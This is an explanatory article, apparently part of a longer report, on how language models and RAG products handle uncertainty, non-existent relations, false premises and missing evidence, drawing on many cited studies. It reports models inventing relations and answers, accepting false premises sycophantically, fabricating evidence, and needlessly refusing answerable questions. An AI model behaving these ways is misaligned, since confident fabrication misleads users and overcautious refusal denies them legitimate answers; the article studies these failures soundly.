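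This evidence is limited because the researchers chose cases where their method had worked, and they had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so they believe they have found only part of the mechanism. They also leave open whether the mechanism reflects any real knowledge of what the model knows, or only a guess that the model can answer questions about famous people.

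### Using the signal in a reply

Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging what one knows, from control, which is acting on that judgement. Zong and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. It helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict, because a model can have useful information about its own uncertainty and still answer every question.

GPT-5 mini did almost exactly that on PopQA when it had no special instructions. Yet when Zong and colleagues ranked its answers by its stated confidence and withheld the lowest 44%, they caught 66% of the wrong answers and kept 82% of the right ones. Of the remaining answers, 32% were wrong. The confidence scores were poorly calibrated but ranked the answers fairly well, so a simple rule outside the model could use them to decide which answers to withhold.

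For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an outside rule made no such difference. When the prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", 32.5% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, gave an error rate of 33.0%. For this model, the instruction alone screened out wrong answers about as well as stated confidence did.

A model can also decline questions regardless of whether it knows the answers. Given the same invitation, Meta's Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Counting refusals would make it look extremely cautious, but it withheld nearly everything it could have answered correctly. To find out whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong, a test has to require a best guess on each declined question, as this one did, and check whether those guesses are less accurate than the answers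 the model gave freely.

The lack of abstentions in *Honesty over Accuracy* shows a failure of control, but the models may still have had some sign of which answers were doubtful. The simulated shop shows poor control more clearly, because training changed the assistant's claims much more than its estimates of what was likely.

### Which claims survive

Kalai and colleagues' approach depends on models having a usable signal of uncertainty, and models do have one for many factual questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal also supports their view that later training can teach a model to decline, because the model invented an answer when it was simply continuing text. Their proposal to state a threshold in each question also requires a model's confidence to be accurate near that threshold. To follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 90% sure", a model needs confidence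 that is accurate around 90%, and GPT-5 mini's stated confidence is not. This does not show whether training with penalties can correct the problem.

The calibration results are weak evidence for the third explanation. Preference training made Mistral-7B's probabilities less accurate, but rewards based only on correctness could do the same, so this is not good evidence that people like confident replies. The shop experiment is still better evidence of that. The GPT-5 mini results are compatible with the third explanation, since the model had information about its uncertainty that its ordinary answers left out, but they don't show whether human approval, accuracy scoring or something else caused the omission.

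Something inside a model does distinguish what it can answer from what it can't, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim, but they are right that no part of the model compares its answers with the world. Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers to the same question agree in meaning, and the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds largely to whether a name is familiar. Neither will catch a mistake that the training text repeats often enough, which only an outside source can expose.

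Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether a model has the particular fact a question asks for, as the reply about Karpathy showed. The risk of an unsupported answer may be greater when a question asks how two well-known names are connected, because the model can recognise both even if no connection exists.

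## What happens when the question asks for a connection that does not exist?

Suppose the film company's files mention the Production Guild and a lighting supplier called Northlight, but never say that the two have anything to do with each other. This is a no-relation case, in which the correct finding is that the text states no relation. An employee could ask about the pair in several ways:

- "What is Northlight's relation to the guild?" allows for there being none, so "the files don't mention one" answers it directly.
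- "Which guild event does Northlight sponsor?" assumes that Northlight sponsors one. Any reply that names an event is unsupported.
- "Why did the guild's new rules make Northlight raise its prices?" assumes that the guild has new rules, that prices rose and that the rules were the cause. A reply that begins with "because" accepts all of this.

Saying that no relation appears in the files is a weaker claim than saying that none exists. Northlight may sponsor an event that nobody at the company wrote about, so a system that denies any link also makes a claim its documents don't support.

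### When the list of relations has no "none"

Relation extraction turns text into a database of links. A program reads a sentence that mentions two things and picks the relation between them from a fixed list. If it must choose from "owns", "employs", "supplies" and "sponsors", it will report a false relation for every unrelated pair, just as a search ranking always has a top result. Testing the program only on related pairs can't reveal this error.

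Adding "no relation" to the list of labels makes a correct answer possible, but a model may rarely choose it. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on SciERC, a scientific dataset with seven relations such as "used for" and "part of". They first gave the model only related pairs, without the "no relation" label, and then added the unrelated pairs and that label.

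| | Related pairs only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Related pairs in the test | 980 | 980 |
| Unrelated pairs in the test | 0 | 1,475 |
| Correct relations reported | 361 | 377 |
| False relations reported | 576 | 1,955 |
| Share of reported relations that were correct | 38.5% | 16.2% |

The model found about as many true relations in both tests, so its results on related pairs did not indicate how it would handle unrelated ones. It reported a relation for 1,430 of the 1,475 unrelated pairs, or 96.9%. It chose "no relation" only 45 times and was right every time. One label, "evaluate for", accounted for 851 of the 1,955 false reports, so the model may have used it as a default. The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 also tended to avoid choosing "none of the above".

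Some of these errors are debatable, because "no relation" here means only that none of the seven labels fits. Yang and colleagues cite a sentence about applying a model to one language task "instead of" another. A language model labels the two tasks as compared, but the correct label is "no relation". A person might well say the sentence contrasts them. Still, borderline cases are unlikely to explain an error rate of 97%.

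### Why most reported links can be false

In ordinary documents, unrelated pairs of names usually far outnumber related ones. A set of files that mentions 45 people and companies has 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 possible pairs, and the text will describe a relation for only a few of them.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 pairs of items for a connection, and only 50 of the pairs are connected. If it finds 90% of the real connections and wrongly reports one for 30% of the unconnected pairs, it reports 45 real connections and 285 false ones. Only about 14% of the connections it reports are real.

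The general formula is:

share of findings that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of pairs that are related, r is the share of true relations the system finds, and f is the share of unrelated pairs it reports as related. In the table, p is 5%, r is 90%, and only f varies.

| False-report rate (f) | True findings | False findings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
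| 96.9% | 45 | 921 | 5% |
| 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| 7.9% | 45 | 75 | 37% |
| 1% | 45 | about 10 | 83% |

Finding more of the true relations barely raises the share of findings that are real. If the system with a false-report rate of 30% found all 50 true relations, that share would rise only from 14% to 15%. For at least half of its findings to be real, a system that finds 45 of the true relations must keep its false-report rate below 4.7%.

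SciERC is much easier than this example because 40% of its pairs are related. A company that expects a published precision score to hold for its own files could get a much lower one.

### Training a model to report no relation

Yang and colleagues built a system called DEPTH to reduce these false reports. It works in three steps:

1. A grammar parser finds the shortest chain of words connecting the two names. In a long sentence about a new method for making a system more accurate, the chain is "methodology → improve → accuracy".
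2. The language model shortens the sentence to the part around that chain, then chooses a relation or "no relation".
3. The model looks at its choices for all the pairs in the sentence together and corrects omissions and contradictions.

They also trained the model with reinforcement learning. Their reward model received only the task, the shortened sentence, the pair, the chain and the chosen label, so it could not reward an explanation for being long or persuasive. The next table gives the average false-report rate over eight datasets for different versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

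| Version | Unrelated pairs given a relation |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80.7% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 53.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 42.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 23.1% |
| DEPTH | 7.9% |

Earlier methods also invented relations. In the same comparison, QA4RE, which recasts the task as question answering, did so for 48.7% of unrelated pairs, and GPTRE, which looks up similar solved examples to put in the prompt, did so for 34.1%. Both used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

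A larger model alone does not solve the problem. With a plain prompt, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 invented relations for 86.9% of the unrelated pairs in SciERC. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model using DEPTH did so for 12.9%.

Ordinary RLHF greatly reduced false claims here but increased them in the simulated shop. The reward probably explains the difference, since Yang and colleagues took their preference data from labelled training examples rather than from customer satisfaction.

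DEPTH also misses real relations. When it answered "no relation" on SciERC, it was right 79% of the time. With 1,475 unrelated pairs in the test, that means it wrongly marked roughly 340 of the 980 related pairs as unrelated. TriMF, a specialised extraction system built on an older kind of pretrained language model, did better on both measures, with a false-report rate of 6.2% against DEPTH's 12.6% on that dataset. DEPTH overtook it only with the 72-billion-parameter model. A company with a fixed list of relations and plenty of labelled examples may not need a chatbot for this job.

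### Relations that supply an answer for anything

Models also invent some relations more readily than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about made-up subjects, with questions such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" The models could not have learned the answers, so they should have declined to answer. Instead, their replies included the United States for Tedoso Hall and Golan Vekstein for the CEO.

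Their explanation concerns how a model gets from a subject to the answer. Each is a vector inside the model, and for some relations a single formula comes close to converting one into the other:

ô = W s + b

The formula ô = Ws + b predicts the answer's vector, ô, from the subject's vector, s. W is a grid of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a vector added to the result. Both are the same for every subject. Researchers call a relation linear when such a formula fits it well.

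A toy example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how a model can give a false answer about a landmark that doesn't exist. Suppose the formula for a landmark's country is "double the number and add 1". The Eiffel Tower is at 1, which gives 3, the position of France. The Colosseum is at 2, which gives 5, the position of Italy. The model places the unfamiliar name Tedoso Hall at 1.9 because of its spelling and context. The formula gives 4.8, which is closest to Italy. The formula works for any number, so nothing in the result indicates that the hall doesn't exist.

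No simple formula turns a company into its chief executive, so a model has to store each name separately. When it hasn't stored a name, it has no ready-made answer. Lu and colleagues therefore expected models to decline to answer more often when asked about less linear relations.

They fitted the formula on 75% of the known examples of each relation and tested it on the rest. Their score for linearity was:

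Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vector of the true answer is o, so the score measures how much closer the formula gets to the direction of o than the subject's vector already was. The score was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's CEO.

They then asked four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. Depending on the model, the correlation across relations between linearity and the share of questions that drew an invented answer ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Linearity therefore statistically accounts for about a third of the variation between relations in the weakest case and 70% in the strongest. The correlation was 0.90 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but 0.58 for a Mistral model with 123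 billion.

Lu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that linearity causes the false answers. A short list of common answers could also encourage guessing, and there are far fewer possible countries or constellations than names for a CEO. The researchers tried to adjust for this and still found a relationship, though they say they could not fully separate the two influences. They also fitted the formula on real subjects and did not test whether the models use it on invented ones. The instruction to answer with "a single short phrase" may have made refusals rarer, which would affect the overall rates more than the differences between relations.

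The same structure seems to help when a model does know the answer. On questions about real subjects, answers to more linear relations were more often correct, and the wrong ones were more often plausible. Asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera part, one model answered "Nike", which is wrong but does make products. Asked who the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was, it answered "Salomon Menuhin", but the researchers could find no publicly known person of that name.

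This complicates the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which an unfamiliar name strengthens a default refusal. Whether a model declines may depend on the relation as well as the name. But all the subjects in this test were invented, so it doesn't cover questions about two familiar things that have no connection.

### Questions that take the link for granted

Datasets of questions with false presuppositions include questions about connections that do not exist. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes the main ones. CREPE takes its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them presuppose something false. (QA)² uses real search queries. FalseQA was used to train models to reject false premises, with ordinary questions mixed in so that the models would still answer those.

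More recent datasets include false premises on purpose. Syn-QA² takes true facts from Wikidata, a public database, and swaps one of the names, which can create a false connection between two real things. It pairs each false-premise question with one whose premise is true. Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked.

Models vary widely in how they handle false premises. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of false premises, while a Llama model accepted 50% and a Mistral model accepted 92%.

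Models that write out their reasoning before answering do somewhat better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests. The mildest was a neutral question. In the other four, the user expressed a tentative belief in the claim, referred to evidence for it, asked for an article supporting it, or demanded one with citations. They tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different amounts of reasoning.

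With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five versions. For demands with citations, the range was 37% to 70%. Part of that increase may come from the task, since a user who asks for a persuasive article gives the model an instruction as well as a premise. The increase is also consistent with sycophancy, because the stronger wordings make the user's belief clearer.

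Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to about 11 percentage points, but it also made the models more likely to accept or reject claims outright. Some claims were only partly true, and the correct response was to do neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded correctly to 18.5% of these claims without reasoning and only 5.0% with it.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the written reasoning expressed some uncertainty, and in most of those a small factual error then led to a confident conclusion. About 12% of the 240 replies contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

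### The cost of challenging too much

A builder can tell the model to look for false premises in a question before answering it. In one common method, the model lists everything the question takes for granted and checks each item. Wang and colleagues found that methods that caught more false premises also tended to reject more true ones.

The checking step was the main weakness. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash individual presuppositions to judge, with web search available. On Syn-QA², it rejected 93.7% of the false ones but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. On Cancer-Myth, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. The researchers conclude that models often reject a statement because they can't verify it, treating a link they found no evidence for as one that doesn't exist.

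How much this matters again depends on how often questions contain false presuppositions. In 100 real chatbot questions that the researchers labelled by hand, about 13 did. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one presupposition, and 130 of these are false. At the Syn-QA² rates, the checker would correctly reject about 122 presuppositions and wrongly reject about 206, so only 37% of its rejections would be correct. At the Cancer-Myth rates, only 17% would be correct.

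When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% figure, simply asking the model to answer the question gave the best overall score on all four datasets. That ranking gives equal weight to needless corrections and endorsed falsehoods. For a question about stopping chemotherapy, most people would accept many needless corrections to prevent one dangerous answer. The 13% is also uncertain, since a sample of 100 is consistent with a rate from about 8% to 21%. The researchers expect a higher rate in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less.

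When a question assumes a connection that the files don't show, a RAG system can say so instead of accepting or denying the premise. For example, it can reply that the files mention the guild's rules and Northlight's prices but do not connect them. This is true whether or not the connection exists elsewhere. Builders would have little reason to prefer this reply if scoring recognised only "accepted" and "corrected" answers.

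### Loaded medical questions

In February 2025, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues put 50 medical questions to each of five chatbots (*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, BMJ Open, 2026). They chose topics that attract misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Two experts in each field rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

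Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots rarely included caveats and declined to answer only twice. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

The study tested chatbot versions that were already old at the time, but news coverage presented its results as a verdict on AI chatbots. The versions listed in Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, include ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. According to BMJ Group's statement, 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports instead that 58% were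 problematic to any degree, which is easier to reconcile with the study's finding that the chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality.

The study is weaker evidence about false presuppositions than its use of loaded questions suggests, because its published totals combine questions that contain them with questions that don't. For example, "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" falsely assumes that some are, while "Does 5G cause cancer?" can be answered "no." The totals therefore can't show how much of the trouble came from false premises.

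Open questions drew 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. They usually asked for a list, while closed questions had a fixed set of answers. A request for a list tends to assume that there is something to put on it, just as "Which guild event does Northlight sponsor?" assumes that Northlight sponsors one. Longer answers also contain more statements that could be wrong, so this assumption may explain only part of the gap between open and closed questions.

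### Real links that an answer overstates

A reply can also report a real link as stronger or more general than its source does. This is hard to notice because a reader who checks the citation will find that the source does discuss the link.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

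- The summary drops the numbers or the group studied, so that a finding about some participants becomes "parental warmth is protective".
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes something that happens generally.
- It turns a finding into advice. "OCD patients benefit from CBT", a form of talking therapy, becomes a recommendation that they should have it.

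Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarize the abstracts, 65 of the summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Across the models tested with both prompts, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

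Not all models did this. The summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the ranking may have changed.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard under which "the drug reduces pain" counts as broader than "the drug reduced pain", even if the drug does reduce pain in general. They measured faithfulness to the text and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Faithfulness is the right thing to measure for a RAG system, but for someone who wants to know whether a treatment works, a change of tense matters far less than failing to mention that the trial included only men over 60.

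### Causes read into data that show none

A system can also overstate a link by treating two things that occur together as cause and effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested this with an exercise that psychologists use on people. The model reads a list of 20 to 100 patients that records whether each one took a treatment and whether they recovered. It then rates the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

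| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the treatment | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

In this example, the recovery rate was 40% with or without the treatment, so the data give no reason to think the treatment works. The two rates were equal in all 1,000 lists in the test, and Carro and colleagues treated 0 as the correct rating.

GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did in 4.6% of cases and Gemini in 20.5%.

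Medical knowledge can't explain why the models gave ratings above zero. Some of the lists named real drugs that work, such as paracetamol for fever, but the models rated invented treatments for invented diseases, if anything, slightly higher.

The rating scale is a more serious concern, because a model may avoid extreme numbers whatever the question, and here the correct answer was at the end of the scale. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later tests offer a plain choice between answers. They also did not ask the models to write out their reasoning, which might have led the models to count the patients and compare the two rates. The models date from 2024, and the test is weak evidence of how newer ones would do.

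Other tests found similar results without using a long list of patients. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), included cases where two things were merely correlated and cases where the supposed effect came before the cause. The models often inferred a causal link anyway. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which language models did little better than chance at judging whether a causal claim followed from a set of correlations.

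In the treatment test, each list contained enough data to show that recovery was equally likely with or without treatment. The models still rated the treatments as effective, so missing information did not cause their error.

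## Does retrieval reduce unsupported answers or encourage them?

Retrieval can give a model facts it never learned. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model doesn't need to guess it when a retrieved document states it. A document can also correct a mistake that the training text repeats.

Retrieval doesn't help when the passages it returns are on the subject but lack the answer. The model might detect that the answer is missing and decline to respond, or the extra text might make it more likely to answer anyway.

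### What retrieval gains

*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, the August 2026 test of three commercial products, shows that retrieval can greatly reduce wrong answers. The researchers asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each. Without documents, GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% correctly, declined 16.0% and got 55.4% wrong. OpenAI's RAG product, using the same model and a store of 1,000 documents, answered 94.8% correctly and got 1.9% wrong.

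These conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers had collected one web document for each question and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. A company's files rarely match its employees' questions this well.

Retrieval can reduce wrong answers only slightly. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Musique, a dataset whose questions each require combining two to four facts. With retrieved passages, the model's correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. Most of the rise in correct answers was matched by a drop in abstentions, from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, whose questions also often require combining facts, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2% and abstentions rose slightly.

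### When passages contain enough

Joren and colleagues wanted to separate errors caused by passages that lack the answer from errors caused by models that misuse good passages. They call a context sufficient if its passages support some plausible answer to the question. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a builder can use it on live questions, but passages that pass it can still be wrong.

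Passages fail the test if they leave out a step needed to reach the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passages also include the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

The researchers labelled 115 sets of passages by hand, then tested whether a program could reproduce their labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one solved example, matched the labels 93% of the time. Searching the passages for the known correct answer matched them only 81% of the time. The researchers instructed Gemini to list everything it needed to establish, including the question's assumptions, so Gemini's check can also catch some false assumptions.

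Gemini then labelled samples from existing benchmarks. Musique supplies 20 passages per question, yet 55.4% of the sampled questions lacked sufficient context. A low score on such a benchmark can therefore result as much from inadequate passages as from the model's own errors.

The table shows how five models did on the 115 hand-labelled examples. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

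| Model | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1, 1.6, 14.3 | 9.6, 50.0, 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5, 4.8, 12.7 | 23.1, 61.5, 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7, 11.1, 3.2 | 9.6, 53.8, 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8, 4.8, 17.5 | 7.7, 73.1, 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4, 3.2, 25.4 | 9.6, 55.8, 34.6 |

Better retrieval would prevent many of these errors but not all, since most of the models still answered more than a tenth of the questions incorrectly when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, every model abstained on at least half of the questions, but three of the five answered more than a third incorrectly.

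The paper's introduction is more pessimistic, stating that models without sufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain, especially on questions that combine several facts. Only 52 of the hand-labelled examples had insufficient passages, and on these no model answered wrongly more often than it abstained. That result may not hold more widely, but it shows that the balance between errors and abstentions depends heavily on the questions.

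Models also answered many questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 49.5% of such questions in Musique. Some needed only a yes or no, or a choice between two bands, so a guess had a good chance of being right. For others, the passages contained one fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. These answers are still unsupported for a company that wants answers only from its files.

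### Whether passages discourage abstention

Joren and colleagues report that models abstain less often when they are given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident.

But these rates include questions that the passages answered. A model that declines without documents and answers correctly with them is doing what its builder wants. To show that passages encourage unsupported answers, a test has to use only questions the passages don't answer and compare the model's replies with and without them. The paper separates results by whether the passages were sufficient only for models that had passages, so it doesn't include this comparison.

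Its proposed remedy uses two pieces of information to predict whether an answer is wrong. One is the model's rating of its own confidence, and the other is a yes-or-no label for sufficiency from a smaller model. A logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines them:

chance of being right = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

Sufficiency is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if they aren't, and the builder fits a, b and c to past answers. Suppose they are −2, 3 and 1, and the builder withholds any answer with less than a 60% estimated chance of being right. An answer with 70% confidence has an estimated chance of 75% if the passages are sufficient and 52% if they aren't, so the user sees it only in the first case. At 90% confidence, the user sees the answer even if the passages are insufficient, because its estimated chance is still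 67%.

That flexibility allows correct answers that a simple rule against answering without sufficient passages would block. It also allows confident unsupported answers, so a company that wants answers only from its files would need the simple rule.

Combining sufficiency with confidence, instead of using confidence alone, raised the proportion of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma answered. The gain depended on the model, the questions and how many of them the system attempted. Gemma showed no gain on Musique because the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero.

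The researchers also tried to teach the Mistral model to abstain. They trained it on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them where the passages were insufficient. After training, it abstained on 2.2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A model trained on the same number of examples with all the original answers never abstained, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but too little to offset the rest of the training.

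### Three products and 18 missing answers

The commercial test in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* shows more clearly what happens when the answer is missing. For 18 of its 1,000 questions, the document the researchers had collected turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions and asked each one three times, giving 54 trials per product. A product that answers only from its documents should decline to answer every time.

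| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Answered when the fact was missing | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 0.862 |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 55.4% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

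Google's product was the most accurate and almost never declined to answer, even when its documents lacked the answer. All three products use language models and searched the same files, so traits shared by all language models can't explain why some products declined more often than others. A builder can evidently get a model to decline most questions that its documents don't answer.

The penalised score deducts four points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. For OpenAI's product, it works out like this:

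1. The product was right on 0.948 of the questions and declined 0.033, so it was wrong on 1 − 0.948 − 0.033 = 0.019.
2. Subtracting four times the wrong answers gives 0.948 − 4 × 0.019 = 0.872.
3. The paper also treats a true answer as an error if the documents lack it. The product gave six such answers in 3,000 replies. Each changes from +1 to −4, a loss of five points, so the score falls by 5 × 6/3,000 = 0.010.
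4. The final score is 0.872 − 0.010 = 0.862.

Google's product gave 33 true answers that its documents didn't contain, so it loses 0.055 at step 3. About two-thirds of the final gap between it and OpenAI's product comes from 18 questions at that step. A company that wanted a general assistant would leave the step out, and the two products would then score 0.848 and 0.872.

The 18 questions are also only 1.8% of the test. If the documents lacked the answer to 20% of questions and the products behaved the same way, Google's would give unsupported answers to almost 20% of all questions, and OpenAI's to about 4%.

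Systems also sometimes decline to answer when their documents contain the answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did this 289 times, in about 10% of the trials where the answer was present. In 258 of the 289 cases, its search had returned no sources. OpenAI's product wrongly declined only about 2% of the time, yet it caught nearly as many of the unanswerable questions, so a system can recognise these without refusing many answerable ones.

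*Why RAGs Hallucinate* also traces most wrong answers to passages that didn't settle the question. Excluding the 18 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Google's came with retrieved passages. Google's figure is weak evidence, because its product attached passages to nearly every reply, right or wrong.

CustomGPT.ai employees wrote the paper, but their product came last of the three on the main score, and they have published the logs so that others can recalculate the results. The finding most favorable to their product is its low rate of answers to the 18 questions, and that rate is statistically indistinguishable from OpenAI's. Counted by question, the totals are three out of 18 for CustomGPT.ai and four for OpenAI.

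Repeating 18 questions three times also gives much less information than asking 54 different ones. The researchers hadn't planned this part of the test. As they describe it, the check for missing answers mainly covered the one document collected for each question, so another document in the store could have held some of the answers.

The OpenAI and Google products also received different prompts from CustomGPT.ai's. Theirs included an instruction to rely on the documents and wording for declining to answer, while CustomGPT.ai's lacked the part about declining. This makes CustomGPT.ai's caution more impressive and Google's result worse, because Google's product answered 53 of 54 times despite the instruction. It ran on Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning, so a larger model or more reasoning might have done better.

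### Questions about invented companies

All the questions in the commercial test concerned public facts, which a model may remember from training. The paper suggests, but did not test, that a product that never declines to answer would invent answers about private files, which its model would not have seen in training.

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, come closer by using invented companies, products and people. They wrote 54 questions with passages that answered them, then made 54 more by removing the useful passages and leaving those that only looked relevant. Another six had contradictory or incomplete passages. The researchers told each model to answer from the passages and to say so if the passages lacked the evidence. They tested 15 models in Japanese and English, and the table gives averages across the two languages for five of them.

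| Model | Handled missing or faulty evidence correctly | Declined although the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at recognising bad evidence, but it also refused the most answerable questions. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked it first and not shown this problem. GPT-5 was almost as good at recognising bad evidence and refused far fewer answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both measures, perhaps because it couldn't work out some of the answers.

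Over-abstention also varied with language. Claude Sonnet 4 needlessly declined 8 of 54 answerable questions in Japanese (14.8%) and 20 of the same 54 questions translated into English (37.0%).

Some needless refusals came from how the system split its documents. When a table was too long for one passage, the researchers split it and shuffled the pieces, keeping the column headings on each. Nearly every model failed to find the right entry, and often declined to answer. Builders can reduce these refusals without changing the model by keeping tables intact.

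Models declined far more often in this test than Google's product did in the commercial test. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the model in Google's product, handled 77% of the bad-evidence cases correctly in Japanese and 88% in English. Unfamiliar names may make models more likely to decline, as they did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If so, a product that answers public questions from memory may be more cautious about a company's private files than the commercial test suggests. The two tests used different models, prompts and questions, so this explanation needs to be tested in a direct comparison.

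### How passages change confidence

Researchers can test whether passages themselves make a model overconfident by keeping the questions the same and changing only the passages. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using 2,206 multiple-choice questions about medicine. They gave nine models no passages, an explanation that supported the right answer, three passages from unrelated questions, or the explanation combined with unrelated passages.

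They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four options. Their measure of calibration error is similar to ECE but avoids groups that contain very few answers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then calibration error, both in percent, for prompts that put the passages before the question.

| Model | No passages | Supporting explanation | Three unrelated passages |
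|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 51.5, 5.6 | 86.1, 9.8 | 51.8, 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5, 4.0 | 90.0, 9.4 | 45.7, 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.2, 12.1 | 89.5, 8.6 | 47.3, 11.9 |

Unrelated passages left Phi-3.5's accuracy unchanged but made the model much more confident. Its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 51% to 80%. Qwen2.5-72B became less accurate and more poorly calibrated, while the smaller Qwen model hardly changed.

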